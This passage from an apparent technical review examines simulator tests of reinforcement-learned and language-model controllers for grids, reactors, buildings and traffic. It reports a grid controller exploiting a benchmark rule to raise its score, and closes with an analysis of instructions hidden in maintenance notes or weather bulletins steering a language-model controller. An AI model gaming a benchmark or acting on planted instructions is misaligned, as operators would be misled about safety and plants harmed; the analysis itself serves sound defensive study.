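Under the theorem, the probability that a policy is both unsafe and deployed is at most 10%. This probability is an average over many policies, so it does not bound the risk that the particular policy an operator is about to install is unsafe. If 20 policies in 100 pass and half of those are unsafe, the bound still holds. If fewer than 10% of all policies are unsafe, deploying every one of them would meet it. In the measured results, 4.4% of deployed policies were unsafe, which is better than the theorem requires and compares with 8.6% for the best competing method. The certifier reached a definite decision on 88.6% of policies.

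The guarantee requires the new policy to be exchangeable with the 500 used for calibration. Jang and colleagues trained theirs with 18 combinations of settings and 28 random seeds. An operator breaks this assumption by training 50 policies and submitting the one with the highest reward, or by letting the policy keep learning. The certifier must also stay fixed, and its training, the boundary search and the calibration must use separate data.

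Jang and colleagues state that their guarantees hold relative to the simulator, and recommend running a policy in shadow mode, where its decisions do not reach the plant, before relying on it. They also measured the effect of conditions in service shifting away from the specified mix. A 10% shift raised the share of deployed policies that were unsafe from 4.4% to 7.2%, and a 30% shift raised it to 19.4%. Repeated recalibration under the 30% shift reduced the share to 9.2%, still about twice the original figure.

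## Simulator experiments with supervised and reinforcement-learned controllers

Simulators make it possible to test two controllers that differ in one design choice on the same week of storms and equipment failures, which cannot be done on a real plant because no week can be repeated. Much of the experimental evidence about learned controllers in infrastructure comes from such comparisons, including many from a long series of public competitions on electricity grids.

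### Running a simulated grid

RTE, which operates the French transmission grid, created the Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions to attract researchers to its control problem. *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020) explains that the competitions use an open-source simulator, Grid2Op, because a reinforcement learner cannot train on a physical grid.

The controller has to keep customers supplied for days or weeks. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) sets out the rules of the 2026 competition. A line's loading is the current it carries divided by its thermal limit, the most it can carry without overheating. A line disconnects immediately if its loading exceeds 2, or after its loading has stayed above 1 for more than three five-minute steps in a row. When a line disconnects,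 its power shifts to other lines. Suppose two identical lines, each with a limit of 100 MW, carry 60 MW each. If one fails, the other carries 120 MW and disconnects about 20 minutes later, unless the controller acts first. Enough such failures cause a blackout, which ends the run.

The controller can change the output of power stations, curtail wind and solar power or use storage, but these measures can be expensive. It can also reroute power cheaply by switching lines or changing which lines connect to each other inside a substation. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, count 405 such actions, or 203 without duplicates, on a grid of only 14 substations.

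The first competition, in 2019, used a grid of this size. It ended with ten secret test scenarios, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). The winners trained a Q-learning agent that began by imitating examples. The 2020 grid had 59 lines, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022). *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (2021) reports that a Baidu team with no expertise in power systems won one of that year's contests.

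The successful entries did not rely on learning alone. *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) finds that they typically combine expert rules, a learned policy and brute-force simulation, roughly as follows:

1. Do nothing while every line's loading is below a warning threshold.
2. When a line passes the threshold, get a short list of promising actions from a trained network or from expert rules.
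3. Simulate each action on the list.
4. Carry out the one with the best simulated result.

An expert system without reinforcement learning took second place in 2021.

### How much the learning contributes

Zetto and colleagues ran several generations of these controllers on the 14-substation grid. A full run lasts 8,064 steps, or four weeks.

| Controller | Average steps survived | Share of the full run |
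|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-learning | 89 | 1.1% |
| No action at all | 847 | 10.5% |
| PPO, changing power-station output | 1,670 | 20.7% |
| PPO, rerouting power | 3,250 | 40.3% |
| PPO, rerouting, with staged training | 4,130 | 51.2% |
| PPO with added expert rules | 7,403 | 91.8% |
| Tree search, original reward | 7,486 | 92.8% |
| Tree search, survival reward | 7,937 | 98.4% |

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can change the policy. The tree search, modelled on the game-playing program AlphaZero, simulates sequences of actions before choosing one. Plain deep Q-learning did much worse than taking no action.

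The last two rows differ only in the reward, whereas most neighbouring rows differ in several ways. The original reward falls when lines are heavily loaded or disconnected. The survival reward is 1 for every step on which the grid is working and 0 otherwise. A third reward, which combined operating cost, overloads, spare capacity and closeness to the normal layout, reduced the same search's result to 4,484 steps. Adding sensible-looking safety terms to a reward can therefore make a controller less safe. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the extra terms steered the search away from survival.

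The 98.4% figure is the average proportion of a run that was completed, not the proportion of runs that avoided a blackout. On average, runs ended 127 steps early. If failed runs typically ended halfway through, about one run in 32 failed, which would mean a blackout roughly every two and a half years. The figures are also the best reached during training, so they may somewhat overstate the controllers' performance.

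The 2026 competition, AI4RealNet, used a much larger grid, with 118 nodes, 186 lines and 62 generators. Each run lasted a week, and a simulated opponent disconnected lines without warning in three regions. Krame Kadurha and colleagues entered a controller that ranked in the top five and completed 189 of the 208 final scenarios. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Power Network Topology Control* (2023) reported that even the best agents failed more than 30% of test scenarios, but the grids and scenarios have changed too much since then for the difference to measure progress.

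The 2026 controller has no learned decision rule. It collects candidate actions from a library and an optimiser, simulates each one ten minutes ahead and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. Krame Kadurha and colleagues tried learned parts in earlier versions. A network that proposed extra actions brought no detectable gain, and the best learned ranking only matched the hand-designed one. A policy that chose actions directly, without simulating them, performed worse after training than before. The team also trained supervised models to predict which actions would let the grid survive later failures. These models scored between 0.57 and 0.61, on a scale where a random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Krame Kadurha and colleagues limit their conclusion to the models and data they tried.

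Zetto and colleagues also suspect that search and physical rules matter more than the learned policy on grids. If so, much of the performance in these competitions depends on access to an accurate simulator while the controller is running, and a grid operator would have to supply that simulator.

### Changing one part at a time

Krame Kadurha and colleagues also removed parts of their controller one by one and ran each version on the same 764 scenarios with the same random seeds. The full controller completed 706. The version without one of the two optimisers completed 682. It failed 43 scenarios that the full controller completed, and completed 19 that the full controller failed. If the optimiser made no difference, each of those 62 changed results would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. Removing a method for choosing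 lines to disconnect led to eight losses and four gains, too few changes to tell whether the method helps.

One of the controller's helpful parts exploits a rule of the benchmark. The simulated opponent cannot start an attack in a region while any line it could target there is out of service, so the controller keeps one such line disconnected in each region whenever loadings allow. This cut the number of attacks across the 764 scenarios from 2,378 to 62 and raised completions from 679 to 706. A policy that only reconnects lines completed 92 scenarios, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing, because reconnecting a line allowed the opponent to attack again.

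On a real grid, lightning can still strike a region where one line is already out, so keeping three lines disconnected would weaken the grid without protecting it. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose the trick and say that it depends on the benchmark. A reinforcement learner trained to maximize survival would also be rewarded for using it, and its developers might see only a higher score.

### A shield on a grid controller

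Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, used Grid2Op to separate the effects of a shield and a hierarchy, comparing hierarchical and flat policies with and without the shield. In the hierarchical versions, a trained policy proposes an abstract action and a lower layer carries it out, while a flat policy chooses grid actions directly. The shield simulates the proposed action one step ahead and rejects it if any line would exceed its limit. Malik trained the policies on the 14-substation grid and capped each run at 200 steps, or just under 17 hours at five minutes a step.

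| Test | Controller | Average steps | Average peak loading | Rejections per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation, 30 runs | Flat | 164 | 0.92 | – |
| | Flat with shield | 188 | 0.89 | – |
| | Random actions with shield | 102 | 0.96 | – |
| Forced line outage, 20 runs | Flat | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| | Flat with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| | Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large unseen grid | Flat | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
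| | Shield only | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| | Hierarchy only | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| | Hierarchy with shield | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

In normal operation, the shield lengthened the flat policy's runs from 164 to 188 steps. With random actions, the shielded grid lasted only 102 steps on average, so rejecting every action with a bad predicted next step was not enough to keep it running. The slow pump in the tank example failed in the same way. According to one appendix, the only actions are waiting or disconnecting a single line. If so, several disconnections could pass the check individually but together leave too few lines.

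After a forced outage, the shield tripled the flat policy's survival, but the average peak line loading was still 1.14. This exceeds the limit that the shield was supposed to enforce, even though Malik calls safety a "runtime invariant". One likely reason is that the outage itself overloads lines before the shield has any action to check. If the shield then replaces a rejected action with doing nothing, the overload remains.

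The hierarchical controller with the shield survived every outage run. The shield rejected only about five actions across all 20 runs, so the hierarchy or its choice of actions probably accounts for most of this result. Outage runs of the hierarchy without the shield would have shown how much the shield contributed, but Malik reports none.

The large grid is the only one with results for all four variants, and none of them failed on it. The flat policy's peak loading was 0.88, almost the same as the full system's 0.87. Malik nevertheless writes in the discussion that flat policies broke down on this grid. In a separate test on another unseen grid, the controller lasted 190 steps on average, with a peak loading of 0.84.

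Malik also does not include a do-nothing controller for comparison. On the 14-substation grid that Zetto and colleagues used, such a controller lasted 847 steps on average, more than four times Malik's cap. A controller that mostly waited might therefore do very well in Malik's normal runs, and the flat policy's 164 steps could be worse than no control.

The number of runs is also small. Twenty runs without a failure are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 14% per run. Malik does not say how many runs the large-grid comparison used. The paper's default is five, and five runs without a failure would be compatible with a rate of up to 45%.

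The descriptions of the experiment also conflict. One passage includes changes to power-station output among the actions, which the appendix rules out. The loading limit is 1.0 in one place and 0.98 in another. One passage replaces a rejected action with the nearest safe alternative, while another replaces it with no action. The large grid has 59 lines in one description and 118 nodes in another, but so few lines could hardly connect that many nodes. The text also contains a leftover instruction to replace the figures with charts from a draft. Another researcher could not reproduce this experiment from the paper. Its results support the modest claim that a one-step check helped a weak policy last longer on a small simulated grid.

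Another problem is that Malik's shield looks ahead using the simulator's own model of the environment. In Grid2Op, this look-ahead usually works with forecasts of demand and leaves out surprise attacks, so its predictions can be wrong. But its physics are always correct, because it uses the same power-flow equations and line limits as the simulated grid. Malik accepts that a real grid would need a fast substitute model or cautious approximations. An experimenter could test how well the shield works with an inaccurate grid model by giving it line limits that are 10% too high, or a map of the grid with one switch in the wrong position.

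### A reactor that follows a recipe

*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) compares two ways of using reinforcement learning to control a simulated reactor that makes polymer in batches. In the direct version, the network sets the feed rate and two cooling-water temperatures at every step. The other version keeps the kind of recipe that plant engineers write by hand, which divides a batch into three phases, such as "increase the feed at this rate until the reactor holds this much". The network chooses 14 numbers over the whole batch, including the rates, the target temperatures and the settings of the simple controllers that hold those temperatures.

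Brandner and Lucia trained 288 direct policies, using 96 combinations of settings and three rewards, and tested them on 50 batches. Only 58 policies completed every batch within the five-hour limit, and only two of those broke the operating limits in fewer than 5% of the recorded states. The best one broke them in 1.54% of states. It averaged 6.3 violations per batch, with a standard deviation of about 2, so nearly every batch must have had at least one.

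Over the same number of batches, the three recipe policies, one for each reward, broke no limits. On average, they finished more than an hour earlier than a fixed recipe the researchers had tuned by hand. Both versions trained with heavy penalties for violations, so the penalties do not explain the difference. According to Brandner and Lucia, the recipe policies performed acceptably even early in training, which suggests that much of the benefit came from the recipe itself.

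The recipe reduces the number of decisions, limits what the network can choose and puts simple feedback controllers underneath it, so the experiment can't show which of these features matters most. Fifty batches without a violation are also consistent with a violation rate of up to 6%, at 95% confidence. The test batches used the same reactor model as the training batches and differed only in their starting conditions. A fouled heat exchanger or a faster reaction could still cause a recipe policy to violate a limit.

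### Conditions outside the training data

In *MARVEL*, Zhang, Quinones-Grueiro and colleagues (2023) changed more between training and testing. Each of their agents sets the speed limit on one sign above Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, and all the agents use copies of the same network. An agent receives the speed and density of traffic near its own sign and the next one upstream, and the limit just chosen for the next sign downstream. It then posts 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour.

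Drivers approaching a queue should slow down gradually, so the speed limit on each sign may exceed the limit on the next sign downstream by at most 10 mph. Training penalised violations of this rule, but a penalty could not rule them out, so Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that masked the forbidden limits.

Training used eight signs on seven miles of road, with only 5% of drivers obeying the limits. The tests used 34 signs on 17 miles. One test had changing demand and two bottlenecks. The other two had one bottleneck each, with compliance raised to 50% in one and 100% in the other. Zhang and colleagues report a 63.4% improvement in safety over no control and a 58.6% improvement in mobility over the rule-based system then in use on the road. They measure safety by how much speeds vary between neighbouring sensors, rather than by crashes, and mobility by the length of road where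 traffic moves slower than 35 mph. The tests with higher compliance also had lighter traffic, so only the comparison between 50% and 100% isolates the effect of compliance.

The policy worked with four times as many agents, which is encouraging. The design helps because each agent passes its decision only to the next sign upstream, so the commands cannot form a loop. The traffic still links the signs in other ways. By contrast, the battery controllers that destabilised a feeder kept reacting to one another's corrections.

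None of the three tests removes a sensor or a sign. Suppose a sensor sticks at 30 mph while traffic is flowing freely. The agent's training rewards it for posting 30 at that speed, and the rule then limits the next three signs upstream to 40, 50 and 60. With signs half a mile apart, one bad sensor would slow drivers for nearly two miles. If the sensor instead sticks at 70 during a queue, the rule helps, because its sign can post no more than 40 as long as the next sign downstream detects the queue and posts 30. These predictions follow from the rule and the reward, and an experimenter could check them by freezing one sensor in the simulator.

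Most L2RPN research on power grids used a single agent. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski et al., 2026) presents the first benchmark in which several agents reroute power and adjust power stations.

Tests of supervised models under changed conditions often measure the model's accuracy rather than the plant's safety. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes GENCO, a neural network that calculates how power flows through a grid. Its developers tested it with up to 20 components, such as lines and transformers, out of service. GENCO's typical error was about a third that of standard solvers that use the DC approximation, which ignores voltage changes and losses. Error here means the power left unaccounted for when the predicted state is put into the power-balance equations. Training first on 100 smaller grids halved the data GENCO needed to adapt to a new grid,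 but getting accurate results on an unseen grid without further training remains an open challenge.

GENCO is a solver and does not control anything itself, but a controller could use it to check actions. Whether that would be safe depends more on the worst errors than on the typical one. The reported error is a median, so half of the errors are larger. The most useful test would put GENCO inside a controller, disconnect 20 components and count how often the controller overloads a line because GENCO wrongly predicted no overload.

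### Events the simulator leaves out

Simulators are most useful for testing a single design choice. Krame Kadurha and colleagues compared versions of a controller by running each through 764 one-week scenarios, with the same demand and the same schedule of possible attacks. Those scenarios would take more than 14 years on a real grid. Repeating such a test after an update takes little computing time. In the competition's validation phase, their controller needed less than five hours of computing for 208 scenarios, not counting the simulator's own time.

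Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations on those 208 scenarios to decide which parts of the controller to keep. The finished controller scored 72.9 on them but only 64.4 on the secret final set, although it completed slightly more scenarios there. The team has not found the reason for the lower score, but some of the difference may come from repeatedly tuning the controller on the same scenarios.

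Experimenters can also build model mismatch into a test by training the controller on one model and simulating the plant with another. Bloor and colleagues describe a study of biological processes in which Petsagkourakis and colleagues trained a policy on an approximate model, then continued training it on the true plant dynamics. The policy outperformed a predictive controller because it coped better with errors in the model. Such a test covers only the mismatches that the experimenters thought to include.

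Running more scenarios does not test how a controller handles events that the simulator cannot produce. Grid2Op calculates steady-state power flows at five-minute intervals, so it cannot show an oscillation that builds up within seconds. Malik's policies received complete measurements of the grid, and none of the tests included an incorrect one. A controller with no defence against a stuck meter can therefore score perfectly in these tests.

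## Simulator experiments with language-model controllers

A reinforcement-learning controller trains on the simulated plant before its test, sometimes for millions of steps. A language model usually gets no such training and works only from a written description of the plant. Its results therefore depend on the wording of that description as well as on the model, and an engineer can change the wording in seconds.

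### From measurements to text and back

Most experimenters place the language model above a conventional controller, as a slow supervisor. One cycle typically runs as follows:

1. A program writes the latest measurements, the targets and some recent history into a prompt.
2. The model returns a structured proposal, usually in JSON, a text format with named fields. The fields hold one or two setpoints and a short rationale.
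3. Fixed rules check that every field is present and that the numbers are physically possible. If a check fails, the program asks the model to try again, up to a set number of times.
4. An ordinary controller moves the plant towards the accepted setpoints until the next cycle.

A model can also command equipment directly. Shioda, Terashima and Nagai (2026), in *Evaluating Rollout-Verified Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of a Reasoning Model…*, gave GPT-5 control of a simulated cooling and ventilation system for four office zones in Tokyo. Every five minutes, the model sets four zone dampers, the outdoor-air damper, the chilled-water valve and the fan speed. A program checks that all seven numbers are present and clips any that fall outside the equipment's range. Clipping does not prevent the model from nearly closing the outdoor-air damper when the office is full, and the system has no supervisory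 controller beneath the model to correct this.

### Four controllers on one distillation column

A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it. The lighter component rises and leaves at the top, and the heavier one leaves at the bottom. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) uses a simulated 40-stage column. The target is 99% light component in the top product and 1% in the bottom product. The controller can change how much liquid returns to the top and how much vapour boils up from the bottom. Each change affects both products, so correcting the purity of one upsets the purity of the other.

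The study is a preprint by a single author and covers only this column, with no test on a real one. In its favour, Rosenthal fixed the thresholds for success before running the language model, and reports several predictions that turned out to be wrong. It compares four configurations:

- conventional PID controllers, which react to the size, persistence and rate of change of the error, with fixed setpoints
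- MPC with fixed setpoints
- a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, that proposes both purity setpoints to the MPC every five minutes
- the same language model and MPC with a shield between them

The main comparison leaves out the shield and covers 16 combinations of feed rate and feed composition away from the column's design point. The target acquisition task starts the column with the settings for the design point, and it has to reach the specified purities. The disturbance rejection task starts the column at the specified purities, and the feed then changes. The error is the deviation from specification multiplied by how long it lasts in minutes, so a purity that is off by 0.01 for an hour gives an error of 0.6. The table gives the 95th percentile, the error that only one run in 20 exceeds.

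| Task | Language model with MPC | MPC alone | Error ratio | Upper confidence limit of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring targets | 58.55 | 162.08 | 0.351 | 0.361 |
| Rejecting disturbances | 3.90 | 0.38 | 10.18 | 16.03 |

Rosenthal attributes the first result to the MPC's linear approximation of the column, which fits poorly when the column is far from its target. The language model can then choose better intermediate targets. This explanation is plausible, but a simple rule that approached the target in stages might have done as well, and none of the four configurations includes one. The comparison also omits nonlinear MPC, the natural engineering remedy for a poor linear approximation.

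More seriously, about 416 of the model's 800 target-acquisition runs collapsed. If the error figures cover only completed runs, they leave out more than half of the attempts. An operator would probably not accept a supervisor that fails this often, even if it outperforms MPC when it doesn't fail.

The second result is easier to explain. The right setpoints are still 99% and 1% when the feed changes, so the supervisor should leave them alone and let the controller below respond, but the language model often changed them. In a separate test at the design point, Rosenthal put the model above the PID controllers instead of the MPC, and it made their performance worse after all four feed disturbances. After a 20% rise in feed, for example, the error was 1.02 with the model and 0.33 without it.

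### A shield that simulates the next half hour

Before a proposal takes effect, the shield copies the simulated column in its current state and runs the copy for 30 minutes with the proposed setpoints. It checks the result against nine constraints, which cover the purity of both products, the liquid held at the top and bottom, physically possible flows and compositions, and the limits of the equipment. If any constraint fails, the last accepted setpoints stay in force, and the log records which failed and the margin on all nine. The shield has no learned parts, so an auditor can rerun each decision and get the same answer.

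The shield made the most difference after a 20% rise in feed at one of the 16 operating points. In six of ten runs without a shield, the language model kept resetting its target to the latest reading as the bottom product became less pure. The MPC held the column at each new target until the next reading was worse still. In one run, the bottom product was heading toward 69% light component instead of 1%. The shield cut the 95th-percentile error from 11.5 to 0.77, equivalent to cutting a combined deviation sustained for the whole hour from 0.19 to about 0.013.

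The shield limited the damage but did not return the column to specification. The early steps of the drift pass the check because half an hour at a slightly wrong target breaks no constraint. The harm comes from the sequence of targets, but the shield checks each proposal separately. When it intervenes, it falls back on the last accepted setpoints, which have already drifted by then. Falling back on the original specification would not always work either. In an earlier set of runs, the shield blocked some of the model's attempts to return to specification because the sudden change would have broken another constraint.

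The shield also had an exact model of the plant, because it predicted with the same equations that generated the results, as in Malik's grid experiment. A shield on a real plant could not have this advantage. The simulated shield still had to assume that the feed would stay constant for the next half hour.

### A specification on the limit

Rosenthal then ran the shielded model at four operating points, with five scenarios and ten runs of each. The shield blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, and 534 of those blocks had the same cause. The target for the top product was 99%, and one of the nine constraints set 99% as its maximum. After a disturbance, the MPC settled between 0.004 and 0.063 percentage points above the target, so the simulated copy broke the constraint even when the model had proposed exactly the right setpoints. (Exceeding this limit means that the product is purer than ordered,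 which usually wastes energy but is rarely dangerous.)

At one operating point, the specification failed the check at the first step. The shield had no earlier accepted setpoint to fall back on, so all 50 runs ended at that step. The unshielded model had handled this operating point well.

Some of the blocks were useful, because in 318 cases the shield replaced a wrong proposal with the specification. In another 221 the proposal already matched the specification, so the replacement was identical, and in 51 the shield ended the run. At the design point, in three of the five scenarios, the shield blocked 11 of every 12 proposals, and the language model had no influence after the first one. Errors in these scenarios were equal to or lower than without the shield, and the improvement came from removing the language model's influence. After a 20% fall in feed, for example, the error was 0.061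 with the shield and 0.198 without it.

That last figure differs from the 0.021 error reported for MPC alone in this scenario, even though the shielded configuration is just the MPC when the setpoints are held at the specification. The two sets of runs probably differed in some setting.

Moving the target to 98.9%, or raising the limit slightly, would remove most of the blocks. An engineer could not learn this from the total number of interventions, which could suggest either a very bad controller or a very good shield. The engineer would have to break the count down by constraint, which is easy to do from the log.

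### One added instruction and a second model

The original prompt instructed the language model to minimise the error but did not define it. This could mean holding the specification or keeping the target close to the plant's present state, since either would keep the difference between target and state small. Rosenthal added one instruction to settle the ambiguity and repeated the runs in which the model had kept the target close to the plant's state. Failures fell from six in ten to none at one operating point and from five in ten to none at another. At the first point, the median error fell from 6.40 to 0.126, whereas the shield had reduced it only to 0.486.

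All ten runs with the new prompt gave numerically identical results, so they are much weaker evidence than ten independent tests. Rosenthal kept the old prompt for the main results because of a commitment made in advance. This protects the comparison from later tuning, but it leaves unclear how much of the tenfold deficit in rejecting disturbances comes from one ambiguous instruction.

A second model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super, was tested on all 1,600 runs of the main comparison. It also did worse than MPC at rejecting disturbances, but only by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.0. It finished 33 of its 800 target-acquisition runs, so its results cannot confirm the first model's success at that task. Two other models could not keep to the required output format. The comparison does not isolate differences between the models, because they ran with different sampling settings and only the first reasoned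 at length before each initial proposal.

### Comparisons on buildings, traffic and crops

The office-building experiment compares language models more directly with reinforcement learning. Shioda and colleagues tested the controllers over the same five summer days, against a baseline built on Guideline 36, a standard set of control rules for such buildings. GPT-5, which had no training on the building, used 6.8 to 7.4% less electricity than the baseline across three runs, but it brought in less outdoor air and kept carbon dioxide within its limit less often. A reinforcement-learned policy, trained in the same simulator, used 4.5% less electricity and did better than the baseline on both temperature and carbon dioxide. Cooling hot, humid outdoor air takes energy, so some of GPT-5's extra saving probably came from ventilating less.

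They also trained a much smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, by scoring its commands in the simulator, but 200 training steps did not improve its control. Its predictions of how a command would affect temperature and carbon dioxide were unreliable both before and after training.

They also considered scoring commands with the network that had estimated long-run reward during reinforcement learning. Across 470 commands, its estimates had a correlation of 0.9995 with the simulated outcomes, but it picked the best command in only 7 of 30 situations. The correlation was high mainly because some situations lead to better outcomes than others whatever the controller does. It is therefore very weak evidence that a learned network can compare commands within one situation, as a checker must.

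Model size and training make a large difference in traffic signal control. *OracleTSC* (2026) reports an average travel time of 594.9 seconds for LLaMA3-8B, a small language model, without training for the task, compared with roughly 100 to 120 seconds for reinforcement-learned controllers. Training the language model by reinforcement learning closed most of the gap, but the safety evidence then has to cover a trained policy, as it does for the other reinforcement-learned controllers.

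*LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction* (2026) adds a language model to a controller that already forecasts traffic. The language model added little in routine conditions, where the forecasting controller already did well, but helped more when demand changed suddenly. A review, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), finds no evidence that large multimodal agents control traffic better than specialist methods, and none of the four comparisons it examines fully isolates the language model's contribution. Bahrpeyma and Reichelt similarly find that in manufacturing, controllers that rely on a language model alone have not yet matched trained multi-agent policies on fast, safety-critical tasks. They present this as a limit of the current evidence and do not claim that such controllers could never match them.

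The most dramatic result in favour of language models comes from a simulated wheat field. In *Toward Self-Adaptive Physical AI*, Kaushik, Tan and Yu (2026) compared a team of language-model agents with a PPO policy at choosing irrigation and fertiliser over a 241-day season.

| Conditions | Language-model agents (kg per hectare) | PPO policy (kg per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Site and year used to train PPO | 4,152 | 5,976 |
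| Different site, soil and year | 6,519 | 110 |

The PPO policy had trained on one site and one year's weather, so nothing in its training rewarded it for coping with any other. The comparison therefore does not show that language models cope with change and reinforcement learning does not. The traffic agents on Interstate 24, for example, had handled a much longer road than the one they trained on. The PPO policy also used 141 cm of irrigation in its home conditions, against 21 cm for the language-model agents, which suggests that it was not a very sensible policy even there. Kaushik and colleagues do not report how much the results vary between repeated runs. A fairer test would train PPO on many sites and years and then try both controllers on a new one.

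There seems to be no comparison of this kind for power grids yet. The closest study is *SolarChain-Eval* (Ou, Xu and Zhang, 2026), which simulates an energy market with the roles reversed. Reinforcement-learned policies set the market's incentives, while a language model sets bounds on their actions and reviews risky ones. When the researchers removed the penalty for accepting physically impossible solar generation, the policies exploited its absence to inflate the market. The language model reduced some risks and left a record of its interventions, but it could not make up for the faulty reward.

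### Agents that share a limited supply

Each of these tests has one controller or one cooperating team. In a district where every building has its own language-model agent, the agents may compete for the same electricity without being able to communicate. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) reduces this to a simple game. In each round, three or four agents decide separately whether to request one unit of a resource. An agent gains a point if it requests a unit and there is enough for everyone who asked, or if it doesn't request one and there isn't enough for those who did. Otherwise it loses a point.

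If four agents shared two units and each tossed a coin, they would overload the supply in 5 of 16 rounds on average, or 31.25%. Smaller language models, such as GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, overloaded it in 53.8% of rounds, and larger ones, such as GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 72.5%. The conditions were not fully matched. The agents' prompted personalities and the method of adding randomness may have differed between the two groups, so the gap may not be due to model size. The study gives no confidence intervals.

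Mori and Johnson explain the overloads by similarity. All the agents see the same recent history and reason about it in similar ways. If the last two rounds were quiet, each one concludes that the next will be quiet too, and they all make a request. For N agents that each request with probability p, and whose decisions have correlation ρ, total demand varies by:

variance = N p (1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1) ρ]

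With four agents and p = ½, the variance of the number of requests is 1 if the agents decide independently and 4 if they always decide alike. When they decide alike, either all four request or none does, and overloads rise from 31.25% of rounds to 50%.

Correlation between the agents' requests cannot fully explain the 72.5% overload rate, because the agents also made too many requests overall. An overload takes at least three requests, so average demand must have been at least 3 × 0.725, or about 2.2 units, which is more than the supply. Four independent agents that each made a request in 74% of rounds would cause overloads about as often. The researchers' own similarity measure is consistent with this, showing little correlation between agents even in groups with identical personalities.

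Mixing models from different suppliers might reduce correlation between agents, but it would not help if all the agents ask too often. A cap on total demand, enforced outside the agents, addresses both problems.

Synchronised behaviour does appear in some simulations. In *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025), simulated travellers choose each day between a free road and a faster toll road. When language models made the choices, the share of travellers on each road kept swinging for all 30 simulated days, though this result comes from selected individual runs. Each traveller was reacting to traffic that the others were about to change. The two batteries that overcorrected a feeder's voltage had the same problem, because each reacted to a voltage that the other was about to change.

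### Wording, sampling and delay

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of model. In the resource game with three agents and one unit, Mori and Johnson gave every agent in a group the same short personality description. Agents described as cautious overloaded the supply in 25% of rounds, about as often as a random policy matched to the supply. Agents told to expect patterns to continue overloaded it in 81% of rounds, and those described as optimists in 89%. An operator would be unlikely to describe a controller as an optimist but might well tell it to "keep customers comfortable", and the effects of that instruction are just as hard to foresee.

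Sampling settings are another source of variation. A language model picks each piece of its answer at random from a set of likely candidates, and a setting called the temperature controls how often it picks the less likely ones. Rosenthal tried 45 combinations of settings on Nemotron-3-Super in 225 short runs of an easy scenario at the design point. Without extended reasoning, the error was close to zero at temperatures up to 0.6, rose sharply at 0.8, and became unstable at 1.0. Turning on extended reasoning restored good control at 1.0. An operator who raised the temperature from 0.6 to 0.8 would have no reason to expect a sudden change.

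The operator may not control all the settings. Rosenthal asked the company hosting DeepSeek-V4-Flash to switch off extended reasoning, but the model kept reasoning. Short tests can also miss a weakness that appears only over many cycles. A smaller model with 49 billion parameters passed single-question checks but failed to hold the column steady over a full run.

A controller's response delay matters less when the plant changes slowly. The review of transport agents cites average response times between 12.5 and 20.7 seconds for two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on a task that required software tools. Allowing retries made both models more accurate but lengthened the response time of one from 12.5 to 18.5 seconds. In the Gasan storm described at the start, about 67 m³ of excess water enters in 20 seconds, which is less than 1% of the remaining capacity, whereas a radio controller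 that has to act within a second could not wait that long.

Du and Chan point out that the answer is also based on old data, because the plant keeps changing while the model computes. A safety check should therefore use the plant's state when the answer arrives, not the state in the prompt.

Calls to a language model sometimes fail. In one of Rosenthal's earlier attempts, on a free hosting service, 1,100 of 1,600 runs failed, nearly all because of usage limits, server errors, timeouts or unreadable output. A plant operator would pay for a better service but would still need a fallback controller for an outage. Rosenthal's software ends the run when a call fails, which keeps the experimental data clean but would not be acceptable on a working column.

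### Instructions hidden in data

A conventional controller treats a sensor reading as a number, whatever its source. A language model receives its instructions and data as one stream of text and has no completely reliable way to keep them apart. If a maintenance note, an alarm description or a weather bulletin contains a sentence that reads like a command, the model may act on it. The sentence may be malicious, or it may be innocent, such as an old note telling the night shift to keep a pump off until Monday.

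The prompts in the distillation and building experiments contain only fixed instructions and measurements, so this problem is unlikely to arise there. Those experiments therefore provide no evidence about systems that also read free text, such as the stormwater system of Tian and colleagues, which collects official weather warnings. Reading such text is one of the main reasons to use a language model, so a controller that doesn't read it loses much of the benefit.

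Engineers can reduce the risk by turning outside text into a few fixed fields before it reaches the model that makes the proposal. For example, a weather bulletin might become a rainfall figure and a warning level. A language model that does the conversion can also be misled, but it can pass on only a wrong value, which ordinary range checks may catch.

If the model follows a hidden instruction, a shield checks the resulting proposal like any other. It will not stop a harmful proposal that stays within its constraints, such as a setpoint that wastes energy or slowly moves the plant away from its specification. The early steps of the drift in Rosenthal's column passed all nine checks, and a misleading sentence that stayed in the prompt could cause the same kind of drift. If the sentence came from a bulletin used by several sites, it could affect all of them at once.

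## What logs, explanations and extracted rules reveal

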